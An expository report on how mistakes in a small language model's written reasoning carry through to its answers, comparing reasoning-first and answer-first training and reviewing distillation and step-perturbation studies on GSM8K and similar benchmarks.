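# Error Propagation from Reasoning to Answers in Small Language Models, and the Effect of Answering First

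## What a small model is trained to write, and in which order

A small language model is a text-generating neural network with up to about 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such models need little computing power to run, and practitioners often adapt one to a single job, such as solving arithmetic word problems or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. This can raise accuracy, but it can also lead to what researchers call error propagation, in which a mistake in the reasoning carries through to the answer. For example, a model that multiplies wrongly in its first line may use the wrong number in the rest of its reasoning and in its answer.

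One proposed remedy is to have the model give its answer first and its explanation afterwards, so that an error in the explanation cannot affect the answer. The drawback is that the model must answer without any written working. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so model size matters when interpreting any result. The reasoning or explanation that accompanies an answer is called a *rationale*, whether it comes before or after the answer.

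### How a language model generates text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce a text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer context. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The procedure doesn't delete earlier tokens, so even if the model corrects a wrong number further on, that number stays in the context for every later prediction.

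The simplest way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Jurafsky and Martin note that large models in everyday use mostly sample at random instead, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Several of the main studies of small models still use greedy decoding. It suits the study of errors because the same context always yields the same output. If an experimenter changes one number in a rationale and the answer changes too, random sampling cannot be the cause.

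Training rests on the same prediction. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

loss at position t = −log P(w<sub>t+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t</sub>)

An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all positions. Pretraining does this on billions of words of web text. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set of examples of one task, each pairing a question with the output the developer wants. During training, the context always holds the true earlier tokens, never the model's own guesses, which is called teacher forcing. When the model is in use, it has to rely on its own earlier tokens instead.

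### Where the training rationales come from

People can write rationales by hand, but this is slow and expensive. In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes them instead, and a small "student" model is fine-tuned on the teacher's text. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) follow the usual steps in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They gave each question to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, told it to think step by step, and threw away every sample whose final answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the remaining samples with the ordinary next-token loss. Because the filter checks only the answer, Ho and colleagues point out that a rationale can pass it and still contain mistakes, especially on multiple-choice questions, where bad reasoning may still lead to the right option.

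In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) added the correct answer to the teacher's prompt. The teacher then wrote an answer-aware rationale, which justifies an answer given in advance. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, this raised the share of correct outputs from the teacher, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, from 59.98% to 79.37%. Magister and colleagues inspected a subset of the differences and found that most of the benefit came from rationales in which the teacher had fixed a wrong step or supplied a missing one, rather than copying the right answer onto the same faulty reasoning.

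### Four ways to lay out one example

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a short word problem that is useful for comparing the training targets. Jesse's room measures 11 feet by 15 feet, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet, so she needs 149 more square feet to cover the floor. A developer can train the student model to write this answer in four ways.

| Target | What the student learns to write after the question |
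|---|---|
| Answer-only | 149 |
| Reasoning-first | The floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. 165 − 16 = 149. The answer is 149. |
| Answer-first | The answer is 149. The floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet, and 165 − 16 = 149. |
| Separate tasks with a prefix | With the prefix "label": 149. With the prefix "rationale": The floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet, and 165 − 16 = 149. |

Some papers call the reasoning-first order "pre-thinking" and the answer-first order "post-thinking"; others speak of "rationale first" and "label first".

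The prefix method is the one that Hsieh and colleagues named distilling step-by-step. Each question occurs in training under both prefixes, and the student minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L<sub>label</sub> + λ L<sub>rationale</sub>

The model uses the same parameters for both tasks, so training it to write rationales can change how it answers. At test time, the user supplies the "label" prefix and gets only the answer.

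An answer-first target also needs some care with the loss, because "149" takes up a token or two while the explanation takes up dozens, and the explanation would dominate a plain average. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Semantic-Thinking*, therefore multiply the loss on the answer tokens by a weight α and the loss on the rationale tokens by 1 − α. They consider keeping both parts in one sequence an advantage over the prefix method. With separate prefixes, the answer and the rationale never share a context, so a student can answer 149 under one prefix and arrive at 139 under the other.

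When a model writes its answer first, later tokens cannot change that answer, so the program can stop generation after the answer and skip the explanation. A reasoning-first model has to write its whole rationale before the user gets an answer, and Chen and colleagues observe that rationales are often dozens or even hundreds of times as long as answers. An answer-first student may therefore train on explanations that no user ever asks it to produce. In that case, the rationale can have an effect only during training, as Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*.

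### What the answer can depend on

Write x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint probability of rationale and answer, and Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, set them side by side under the names explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) P(y | x, r)  (reasoning-first)

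P(r, y | x) = P(y | x) P(r | x, y)  (answer-first)

In the reasoning-first line, the answer depends on both the question and the rationale. If the student has written 11 × 15 = 155, it predicts the answer from a context that contains 155, so 139 becomes a likely output. In the answer-first line, the answer depends only on the question, so a slip in the later explanation can't change it. But the student must do the multiplication and subtraction internally before it writes the first digit, without a written 165 to subtract from. The explanation also depends on the answer, so a student that starts with 139 may go on to write a rationale that justifies it.

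Both lines equal the same joint probability. If a model represented that probability exactly, the order of writing would not change how likely each answer was. Real models differ from this ideal in two ways. First, they learn approximations, and some conditional probabilities are much easier to approximate than others. For example, 149 is easier to predict after "165 − 16 =" than directly after the question. Second, a reasoning-first model under greedy decoding writes one rationale and answers from it, rather than averaging over all the rationales it might have written.

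Teacher forcing adds a further problem for the reasoning-first order. In training, the student predicts the answer after a clean rationale from the dataset, but in use it predicts the answer after its own rationale, including any mistakes. Jang and Lukasiewicz tested the effect of this mismatch with the 220-million-parameter T5-base on commonsense questions with three options. Explain-then-predict reached 55.96% when the answering step was trained on human-written explanations, and 65.13% when it was trained on explanations the model had generated. The mismatch therefore seems to lower accuracy. Still, training on generated explanations only matched predict-then-explain, which scored 65.05% without any explanation in the answer's context. The answering step may have learned to discount the generated explanations rather than to use them well.

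### A short history of the two orders

Researchers first trained models to write explanations after the answer. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open the second. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, to predict the label and then write an explanation that began with it. Accuracy was 83.96%, practically the same as the 84.01% of a network without explanations. When they put the explanation before the label, which they considered the more natural order, accuracy fell to between 81.59% and 81.71%.

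The drop is weaker evidence against reasoning first than it appears, because the part of the explanation-first model that chose the label received only the explanation, not the two sentences, and so could not correct for a bad explanation. Putting the explanation first also produced better explanations. In a hand-graded sample, 34.68% of the label-first explanations were correct, compared with 49.8% for the comparable explanation-first network and 64.27% for an explanation-first network with an added attention mechanism.

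Chain-of-thought prompting made the reasoning-first order popular. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its reasoning before its answer. They chose the term "chain of thought" partly because explanations typically came after the answer. The gains were large for models of around 100 billion parameters. Placing the reasoning after the answer did about as well as leaving it out. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

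Researchers used distillation to get around that limit, and the first results, in 2022, were mixed. Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33.33% on the arithmetic set MultiArith after reasoning-first training, against 15.00% after answer-only training. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reasoning-first training scored lower, at 56.76% against 76.17%. Across all twelve tasks, reasoning-first training did better on seven and answer-only training on five.

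Magister and colleagues found that training an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to write its reasoning before its answer raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 8.11% to 21.99%. When they also used a calculator to correct each equation and carry the corrected number into the next, accuracy rose to 38.21%. This 16-point gain includes fixes to errors in the last line, which could not propagate, but it roughly indicates how much accuracy the model lost to bad arithmetic when its reasoning was otherwise sound. Hsieh and colleagues trained their model so that it did not have to write a rationale before answering. Their 770-million-parameter T5 beat a prompted 540-billion-parameter PaLM on one benchmark while training on 80% of the available data.

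In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed putting the answer before the rationale in distillation. They argued that a teacher's rationale usually gives the answer away before the end, so a student trained on such text learns to rely heavily on the rationale, which makes its answers sensitive to errors there. They tested the change on two students of roughly 700 million parameters. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied the same reversal in students of up to 2 billion parameters in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*.

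Reasoning-first remains the most widely adopted target, according to *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, an October 2025 survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. They say one of its two main weaknesses is that small early mistakes can grow along the chain until the answer is wrong. They recommend answer-first training for small models in particular, because such models mostly handle simple questions, need to respond fast and make more errors in their reasoning. The survey shares its lead authors with the 2024 proposal, so its recommendation is not an independent endorsement.

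A year later, Alderete and colleagues still called the placement of rationales unsettled, although they thought the evidence favoured putting the answer first. They cite three studies for this, but two of them, by Jang and Lukasiewicz and by Wadhwa and colleagues, tested only tasks in which the model picks a label or an option from a short list. The problem about Jesse's carpet requires more, because the model has to compute a number that isn't in the question.

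## How a wrong step becomes a wrong answer

A student model that has just written "11 × 15 = 155" still has both measurements of Jesse's room in its context, so in principle it could ignore the mistake and give the correct answer, 149. But there are several reasons to expect a small distilled model to carry the mistake forward and answer 139, and most of them come from how developers train it.

### Clean rationales in training, faulty ones in use

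A distilled student model trains on its teacher's rationales, which are mostly correct, but has to answer from its own. Because of this mismatch, called exposure bias, the student gets little training in reaching a right answer after a wrong step.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) measured the mismatch in a distilled Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters. It used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the student's next-token predictions in student-written contexts with those in teacher-written contexts. The paper concludes that training on correct contexts alone leaves the student increasingly vulnerable to its own deviations. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that the outputs of trained students often differ from their training texts in features such as length, and may reach unfamiliar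 states that end in wrong answers. Jang and Lukasiewicz's experiment with T5-base is consistent with these findings.

The mismatch matters more the more often a student model makes mistakes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, say minor errors are pervasive in small models' rationales, but do not count them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers of up to two digits, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Among Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, only the two 4-billion-parameter models fell clearly short of perfect accuracy on the first step. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns.

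Some slips are digressions rather than arithmetic errors. In one case Chen and colleagues examined, the student model spent most of its rationale on Palm Beach International Airport, which had little to do with the question, and then gave a wrong answer.

### Copying the answer out of the rationale

Rationales usually state the answer before they end. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, collected 935 correct maths solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote without seeing the answer. At least 918 of them contained the answer in the reasoning, where it typically first appeared a little over halfway through. A student model training on such text can predict the final answer well just by copying a number from earlier in the text.

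Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this kind of shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They demonstrated it with a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given goal. Once the first node of the path is in the context, the model can look up each later node, because only one edge leads onward. Teacher forcing always supplies that first node during training, so the model learns the lookup and never learns to choose the right path. Both architectures they tested failed at the task, although it is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal.

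That result does not carry over directly to word problems. It concerns tasks in which an early token depends on a later one, whereas each line of a worked arithmetic solution mostly follows from the lines before it. A student that learns to write 165 and then 149 has learned something useful, and copying 149 into the answer does no harm. But because the student can produce the answer by copying, training does not push it to learn to check the number against the question.

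Chen and colleagues argue that such a student relies on the rationale far more than on the question, so that even irrelevant content can change the answer. As evidence they offered attention maps. When a transformer, the usual type of language model, is about to write a token, each of its attention heads gives every token in the context a weight and combines information from them in proportion:

output of one head = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

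Here a<sub>i</sub> is the weight on token i, the weights sum to 1, and v<sub>i</sub> is a vector the model has computed for that token. Chen and colleagues plotted the weights at the moment of answering for GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA. In the reasoning-first student, nearly all the heavily weighted tokens were in the rationale, and the few in the question were clustered at its end. The answer-first student attended more fully to the question.

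That contrast is weaker than it looks, because an answer-first student has no rationale in its context yet and can therefore attend to little besides the question. Attention weights are also poor evidence of dependence in general. A token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is small. Above the first layer, each vector also mixes in information from earlier tokens, so a weight on a rationale token may reflect information from the question. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019 that showed the problem. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that produced identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith often saw little change when they removed heavily weighted tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that in reasoning models, sentences that received more attention tended to have a larger effect on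 later text, but the correlation was only 0.22.

To show that an answer depends on the rationale, an experimenter has to change the rationale and see whether the answer changes. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines dependence between steps in the same way. A step depends on an earlier one if removing only the earlier one changes what the model writes.

Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, made such a change with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing the model's rationale with one from a different problem. The model scored 43.35% with the swapped rationale, compared with 89.16% with its own rationale and 50.14% when it answered directly. A model that only copied from the rationale would have scored close to zero, so the strong version of the copying argument, in which the model ignores the question, is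 false for this model. However, Yamaguchi only prompted the model. A much smaller student trained on thousands of examples in one fixed format may well rely more on the rationale.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

Answer-aware rationales add a further mismatch. Chen and colleagues asked their teacher to think step by step about "why the answer is" the given one, to reduce small errors and keep the rationale consistent with the answer. The teacher therefore samples from P(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given both the question and the answer, while a reasoning-first student must sample from P(r | x) because it doesn't have the answer yet. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, offer this mismatch as an explanation for why reasoning-first training did poorly on medical records, even though an expert had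 rated the rationales highly.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a teacher that has seen the answer still works it out, by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's context with a random wrong one. The teacher ended up at the planted answer in 59.1% of cases, about 46 percentage points above chance. Much of its reasoning therefore justified an answer it had already been given.

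Lee and colleagues tested how training on solutions written with the answer known affects a model. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to write reasoning that reaches it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before fine-tuning, and the copy trained on answer-aware solutions scored 78.9%. Smaller models lost more under the same procedure. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 94.0% after training on ordinary solutions and 64.8% after training on answer-aware ones, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% and 59.8%. The gap was zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 and about 20 points on the hardest two. There was no penalty on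 multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%, and two more neutral prompts gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Lee and colleagues also took the 438 answer-aware solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, and deleted the line where the answer first appeared. A student scored 64.2% when trained on the original solutions and 88.8% when trained on the edited ones.

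Students learned to name an answer early. A student that doesn't yet know the answer can only guess, and a wrong guess then stays in the context and can propagate like any other wrong step. In the answer-aware student's test outputs, the final answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 74.2% of wrong solutions, compared with 44.7% of correct ones. We would expect this difference if early wrong guesses tend to become the final answer, though harder problems may account for part of it.

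The finding also affects how to read Chen and colleagues' comparison of the two orders. Their prompt is a request for a justification, which suits an answer-first student because its explanation follows the answer both in training and in use. Their reasoning-first students may have started at a disadvantage. It is hard to say how large the disadvantage was, because Chen and colleagues' teacher wrote short rationales, while the solutions in Lee and colleagues' experiment typically ran to around 20,000 characters.

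### How much accuracy the faults cost

Every rationale is either clean, with no wrong step, or faulty. The accuracy of a reasoning-first model therefore splits into two parts:

accuracy = P(clean rationale) × P(right | clean) + P(faulty rationale) × P(right | faulty)

The last factor is 1 minus the propagation rate, which is the share of faulty rationales that end in a wrong answer. This factor is above zero because the model may self-correct, writing that a step was wrong and repairing it. It may also bypass the wrong step, reaching the right answer without using or mentioning that step. Or it may reach the right answer by luck, especially when there are few options.

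Suppose a problem takes six steps, the model gets each step wrong 3% of the time, and it answers correctly after 98% of clean rationales. Then 0.97<sup>6</sup>, or 83.3%, of rationales are clean and 16.7% are faulty. With a propagation rate of 40%, accuracy is 0.833 × 0.98 + 0.167 × 0.60, or about 92%. With a rate of 95%, it is about 82%. The table also includes a model that makes a third as many step errors.

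| Error rate per step | Clean rationales | Accuracy if 40% of faults propagate | Accuracy if 95% propagate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| 1% | 94% | 96% | 93% |

In this hypothetical case, cutting the error rate to 1% helps about as much as cutting the propagation rate from 95% to 40%. The propagation rate matters most for models that often make errors, which is why it gets so much attention in research on small models.

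Yamaguchi supplies real values for all four factors. Human annotation of Qwen3-8B's rationales for the 1,319 GSM8K test problems found 1,201 correct and 118 incorrect. The model answered correctly after 97.25% of the correct rationales and 6.78% of the incorrect ones:

0.911 × 0.9725 + 0.089 × 0.0678 ≈ 0.892

About 93% of the faulty rationales ended in a wrong answer, which accounted for 110 of the model's 143 errors. The other 33 errors followed correct rationales. Yamaguchi corrected ten of these with a decoding method that favours tokens the rationale makes more likely, without making any correct answer wrong. In those ten cases the model had apparently relied too little on its rationale, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues feared.

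The 93% may overstate the effect of faulty rationales. If annotators marked a rationale as incorrect mainly because it arrived at a wrong number, the rate is bound to be high. Problems with faulty rationales are also likely to be harder than average, so the model might have missed some of them anyway. Researchers avoid both difficulties by inserting a wrong step into a rationale that was correct up to that point. In Yamaguchi's data, accuracy rose from 89.16% to 94.93% when the model answered from GSM8K's reference solutions, so a rough estimate is that faulty rationales lowered its accuracy by about six points overall.

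### Whether errors compound exponentially

The figure of 0.97<sup>6</sup> comes from a well-known argument. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, the chance that a text of L tokens has no errors is (1 − ε)<sup>L</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as L grows. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's example, a model with a 1% error rate makes at least one error in a 200-token text more than 86% of the time. The same formula applies to steps of reasoning. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless chain drops to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, as Sinha and colleagues derive. That is about 23 steps at 97% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer chains.

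The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that an error has no effect on the chance of later errors, and that the model never recovers. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries the same risk. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and propose separate error rates for k key tokens and the n − k others:

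P(correct) ≈ (1 − e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup>

If k grows more slowly than the length of the text, reliability declines more slowly than exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this as a synthesis of other people's evidence and have not fitted the curve to data. In a worked maths solution, the key tokens are presumably the numbers and operations, which increase in proportion to the number of steps. Their argument is a good reason to count steps instead of tokens, but it doesn't show that a twelve-step problem is more likely to be solved correctly than the formula implies.

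A model sometimes recovers from a wrong step. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut reasoning texts off after 75% of their length and had the model write the rest again. When the original answer was wrong, a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model repeated it only 38% to 55% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But the different answers may also have been wrong, and some of the texts may have first gone wrong in the last quarter, which the model rewrote. The model was also trained for long reasoning, unlike most student models in the distillation studies.

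Other evidence suggests that the formula can be too optimistic, because errors in the context make new errors more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are older and much larger than the models discussed here. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation, yet in a separate session it answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT and GPT-4 identified 67% and 87% of such claims as false, respectively, when given them in isolation. Most of the false claims therefore resulted from an answer already in the context rather than from a lack of knowledge. Asking for the reasoning first greatly improved accuracy, but an early false step could still lead to further ones.

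Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of past errors on later accuracy and named it self-conditioning. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so a total that was wrong only because of an earlier error didn't count as a new one. They gave models an invented history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. As that share rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an entirely correct history, because the context was long. Very large models largely avoided the drop caused by length, but not the one caused by past errors.

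The size of the effect depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models in the same size range on a counter that only had to go up by one each turn, and the count stayed correct. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong attempts earlier in a conversation with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2. With ten wrong attempts in the context, a model's usual success rate on a problem no longer reliably predicted whether it would succeed.

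Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before each reply, seem to avoid self-conditioning. In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. But those errors were in previous turns, and the models reasoned afresh on each turn without referring back to them. The result doesn't show that a thinking model is unaffected by a mistake in the reasoning it is currently writing.

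Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, express the effect as a recurrence. Let q be the chance of an error at any step when all earlier steps are correct, and let c measure how much past errors add to the risk. The chance of an error at step t is then

q<sub>t</sub> ≈ q + c × (q<sub>1</sub> + … + q<sub>t−1</sub>), which gives q<sub>t</sub> ≈ q(1 + c)<sup>t−1</sup>

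Liu and colleagues offer this as an intuition; they did not fit q or c to data, and their experiments do not test it. It still helps show which part of the decomposition self-conditioning affects. With q = 3% and an illustrative c = 0.2, the error rate rises from 3% at the first step to 7.5% at the sixth. The share of rationales with no errors is 83.3% with or without self-conditioning, because the error rate rises only after a first error. But faulty rationales contain about 1.8 errors on average instead of 1.1. A model that has several errors to repair is less likely to reach the right answer, so self-conditioning should show up mainly as a higher propagation rate.

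How far an error spreads also depends on how the parts of a text depend on each other. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that exponential decline is unavoidable when each part depends on all the earlier parts, but is only the worst case when each part depends on its near neighbours. Depending only on near neighbours gives little protection in a calculation that uses every intermediate result in the next line, because a wrong number can be carried from line to line into the answer.

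### What answer-first order removes

When a model answers first, a wrong step in its rationale cannot affect the answer because the answer has already been written. This is true however often errors would have propagated if the reasoning had come first.

Answering first raises accuracy only if the model is right from the question alone more often than the reasoning-first model is right overall, counting both its clean and its faulty rationales. In the six-step example with 95% propagation, the answer-first model would have to exceed 82%. Yamaguchi's results show how hard that can be. Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer after 93% of its faulty rationales on GSM8K, but it still scored 39 points higher with rationales than without them. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, the advantage was only seven points (78.29% against 71.27%). The model had not been fine-tuned to answer first, and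 such training might narrow either gap.

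## Testing sensitivity by altering a step of the reasoning

Yamaguchi's propagation rate of 93% mixes the effect of wrong steps with the difficulty of the problems they occur in. A tester can separate the two by inserting a wrong step into a correct rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

### The procedure

1. Collect problems with correct rationales, either the model's own or reference solutions written by people.
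2. Alter one step so that it is wrong.
3. Cut the text off straight after that step.
4. Have the model continue from the altered text until it gives an answer.
5. Have it continue from the intact text, cut at the same point, and compare the two answers.

Both runs share the question and everything before the altered step. Under greedy decoding, the alteration therefore accounts for any difference between the answers. Over many problems, the tester can summarise the result as a robustness ratio:

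robustness ratio = accuracy when continuing from the altered text / accuracy when continuing from the intact text

A ratio of 1 means the alteration did not reduce accuracy. Dividing by the accuracy on the intact text adjusts for problems the model would have missed anyway. If the tester keeps only problems the model solves from the intact text, the ratio is 1 minus the propagation rate.

The tester can also sort the continuations by how the model handles the wrong step. Suppose the tester changes the first line of the carpet solution to "The floor is 11 × 15 = 155 square feet" and deletes everything after it.

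| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 155 − 16 = 139. | 139 (wrong) |
| Bypass | 165 − 16 = 149. | 149 (right) |
| Self-correction | Wait, 11 × 15 is 165, not 155. 165 − 16 = 149. | 149 (right) |

Bypass and self-correction give the same accuracy, but a bypass leaves a false line in the explanation with nothing to warn the reader.

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. One model rewrote a sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the rest. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. Changing 24% to 20% in the reasoning changed the result from 7.2% to 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, the model picked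 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, whether or not it became wrong. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the share of changed answers. It was 0.52 for algebra word problems and 0.07 for easy science questions. The model answered 96% of those science questions correctly without any reasoning, so the reasoning was rarely necessary. In a simpler comparison of answers with and without reasoning, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of eight tasks. These results suggested that a wrong step does the most damage when the problem is hard for the model. Two studies from 2026 tested this on models small enough to be relevant to this report, and their results on GSM8K conflict.

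### Large losses from one false equation

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of GSM8K reference solutions and had them finish the work. They used 100 problems for each of five alterations:

- **False equation:** one calculation gets a wrong result, such as 3 + 4 = 8.
- **Changed unit:** a correct quantity appears in another unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes.
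- **False claim:** after a correct equation comes a remark that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- **Missing steps:** the text skips ahead to "Therefore, the answer is:".
- **Redundant steps:** irrelevant facts appear between the correct steps.

The table shows accuracy from the intact text and then from the altered text.

| Alteration | Ministral 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 235B |
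|---|---|---|---|---|
| False equation | 0.80 → 0.22 | 0.95 → 0.39 | 0.96 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| Changed unit | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| False claim | 0.86 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Missing steps | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Redundant steps | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

For the false equation, the robustness ratios are 0.28, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.97. With 100 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so the small models' losses in the first row are far too large to be chance, but many of the differences in the other rows could be.

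In one published example, Mark has 14 buttons, Shane gives him three times as many (42), and Sam then takes half of Mark's buttons. The intact text gives Mark's total as 42 + 14 = 56, and GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 28. When the text was altered to read 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54, subtracted 27 from 54 and answered 27. Both of its own calculations were right, but it did not recheck the sum it had been given.

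Larger models often returned to the correct solution. When a solution contained "40 − 7 = $89", Gemini 3 Flash's response labelled $89 a typo, used $33 instead and reached the right total. Across all 13 models, the robustness ratio for false equations rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in parameters. This slope is rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of several closed models.

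On the results for units, Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that a model using seconds as its unit may not be wrong, because many GSM8K questions do not state a unit for the answer. In the examples of redundant steps, the text already contains the final answer, so the model can succeed by copying it. The near-zero loss on redundant steps therefore doesn't show that small models can ignore a digression halfway through a calculation.

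### Small losses on GSM8K and large ones on harder tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered rationales that the tested model itself had written. They kept only problems that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had the model continue from there. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, which produced 21,238 continuations on GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the propagation rate, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the task in brackets.

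| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, wrong steps propagated more often on tasks where the model was less accurate. This pattern could have come from the kind of alteration, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct, on the other two tasks.

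Further tests on Gemma covered the missing combinations of task and alteration, to separate their effects. False statements on GSM8K propagated in 6.5% of cases, so GSM8K resisted both kinds of alteration. Altered numbers on BBH's multistep arithmetic problems propagated in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the rate for altered numbers on GSM8K. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%.

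That split understates how much the kind of alteration matters. Within multistep arithmetic, false statements propagated in only 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points below altered numbers. In the regression, multistep arithmetic is the hardest of four difficulty levels, and that level contains only altered numbers, so some of the effect attributed to difficulty may come from corrupting a calculation.

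Jia and Mu consider the comparison within MMLU their cleanest evidence because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of alteration. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. The question format cannot explain this range, although the subjects differ in more than difficulty.

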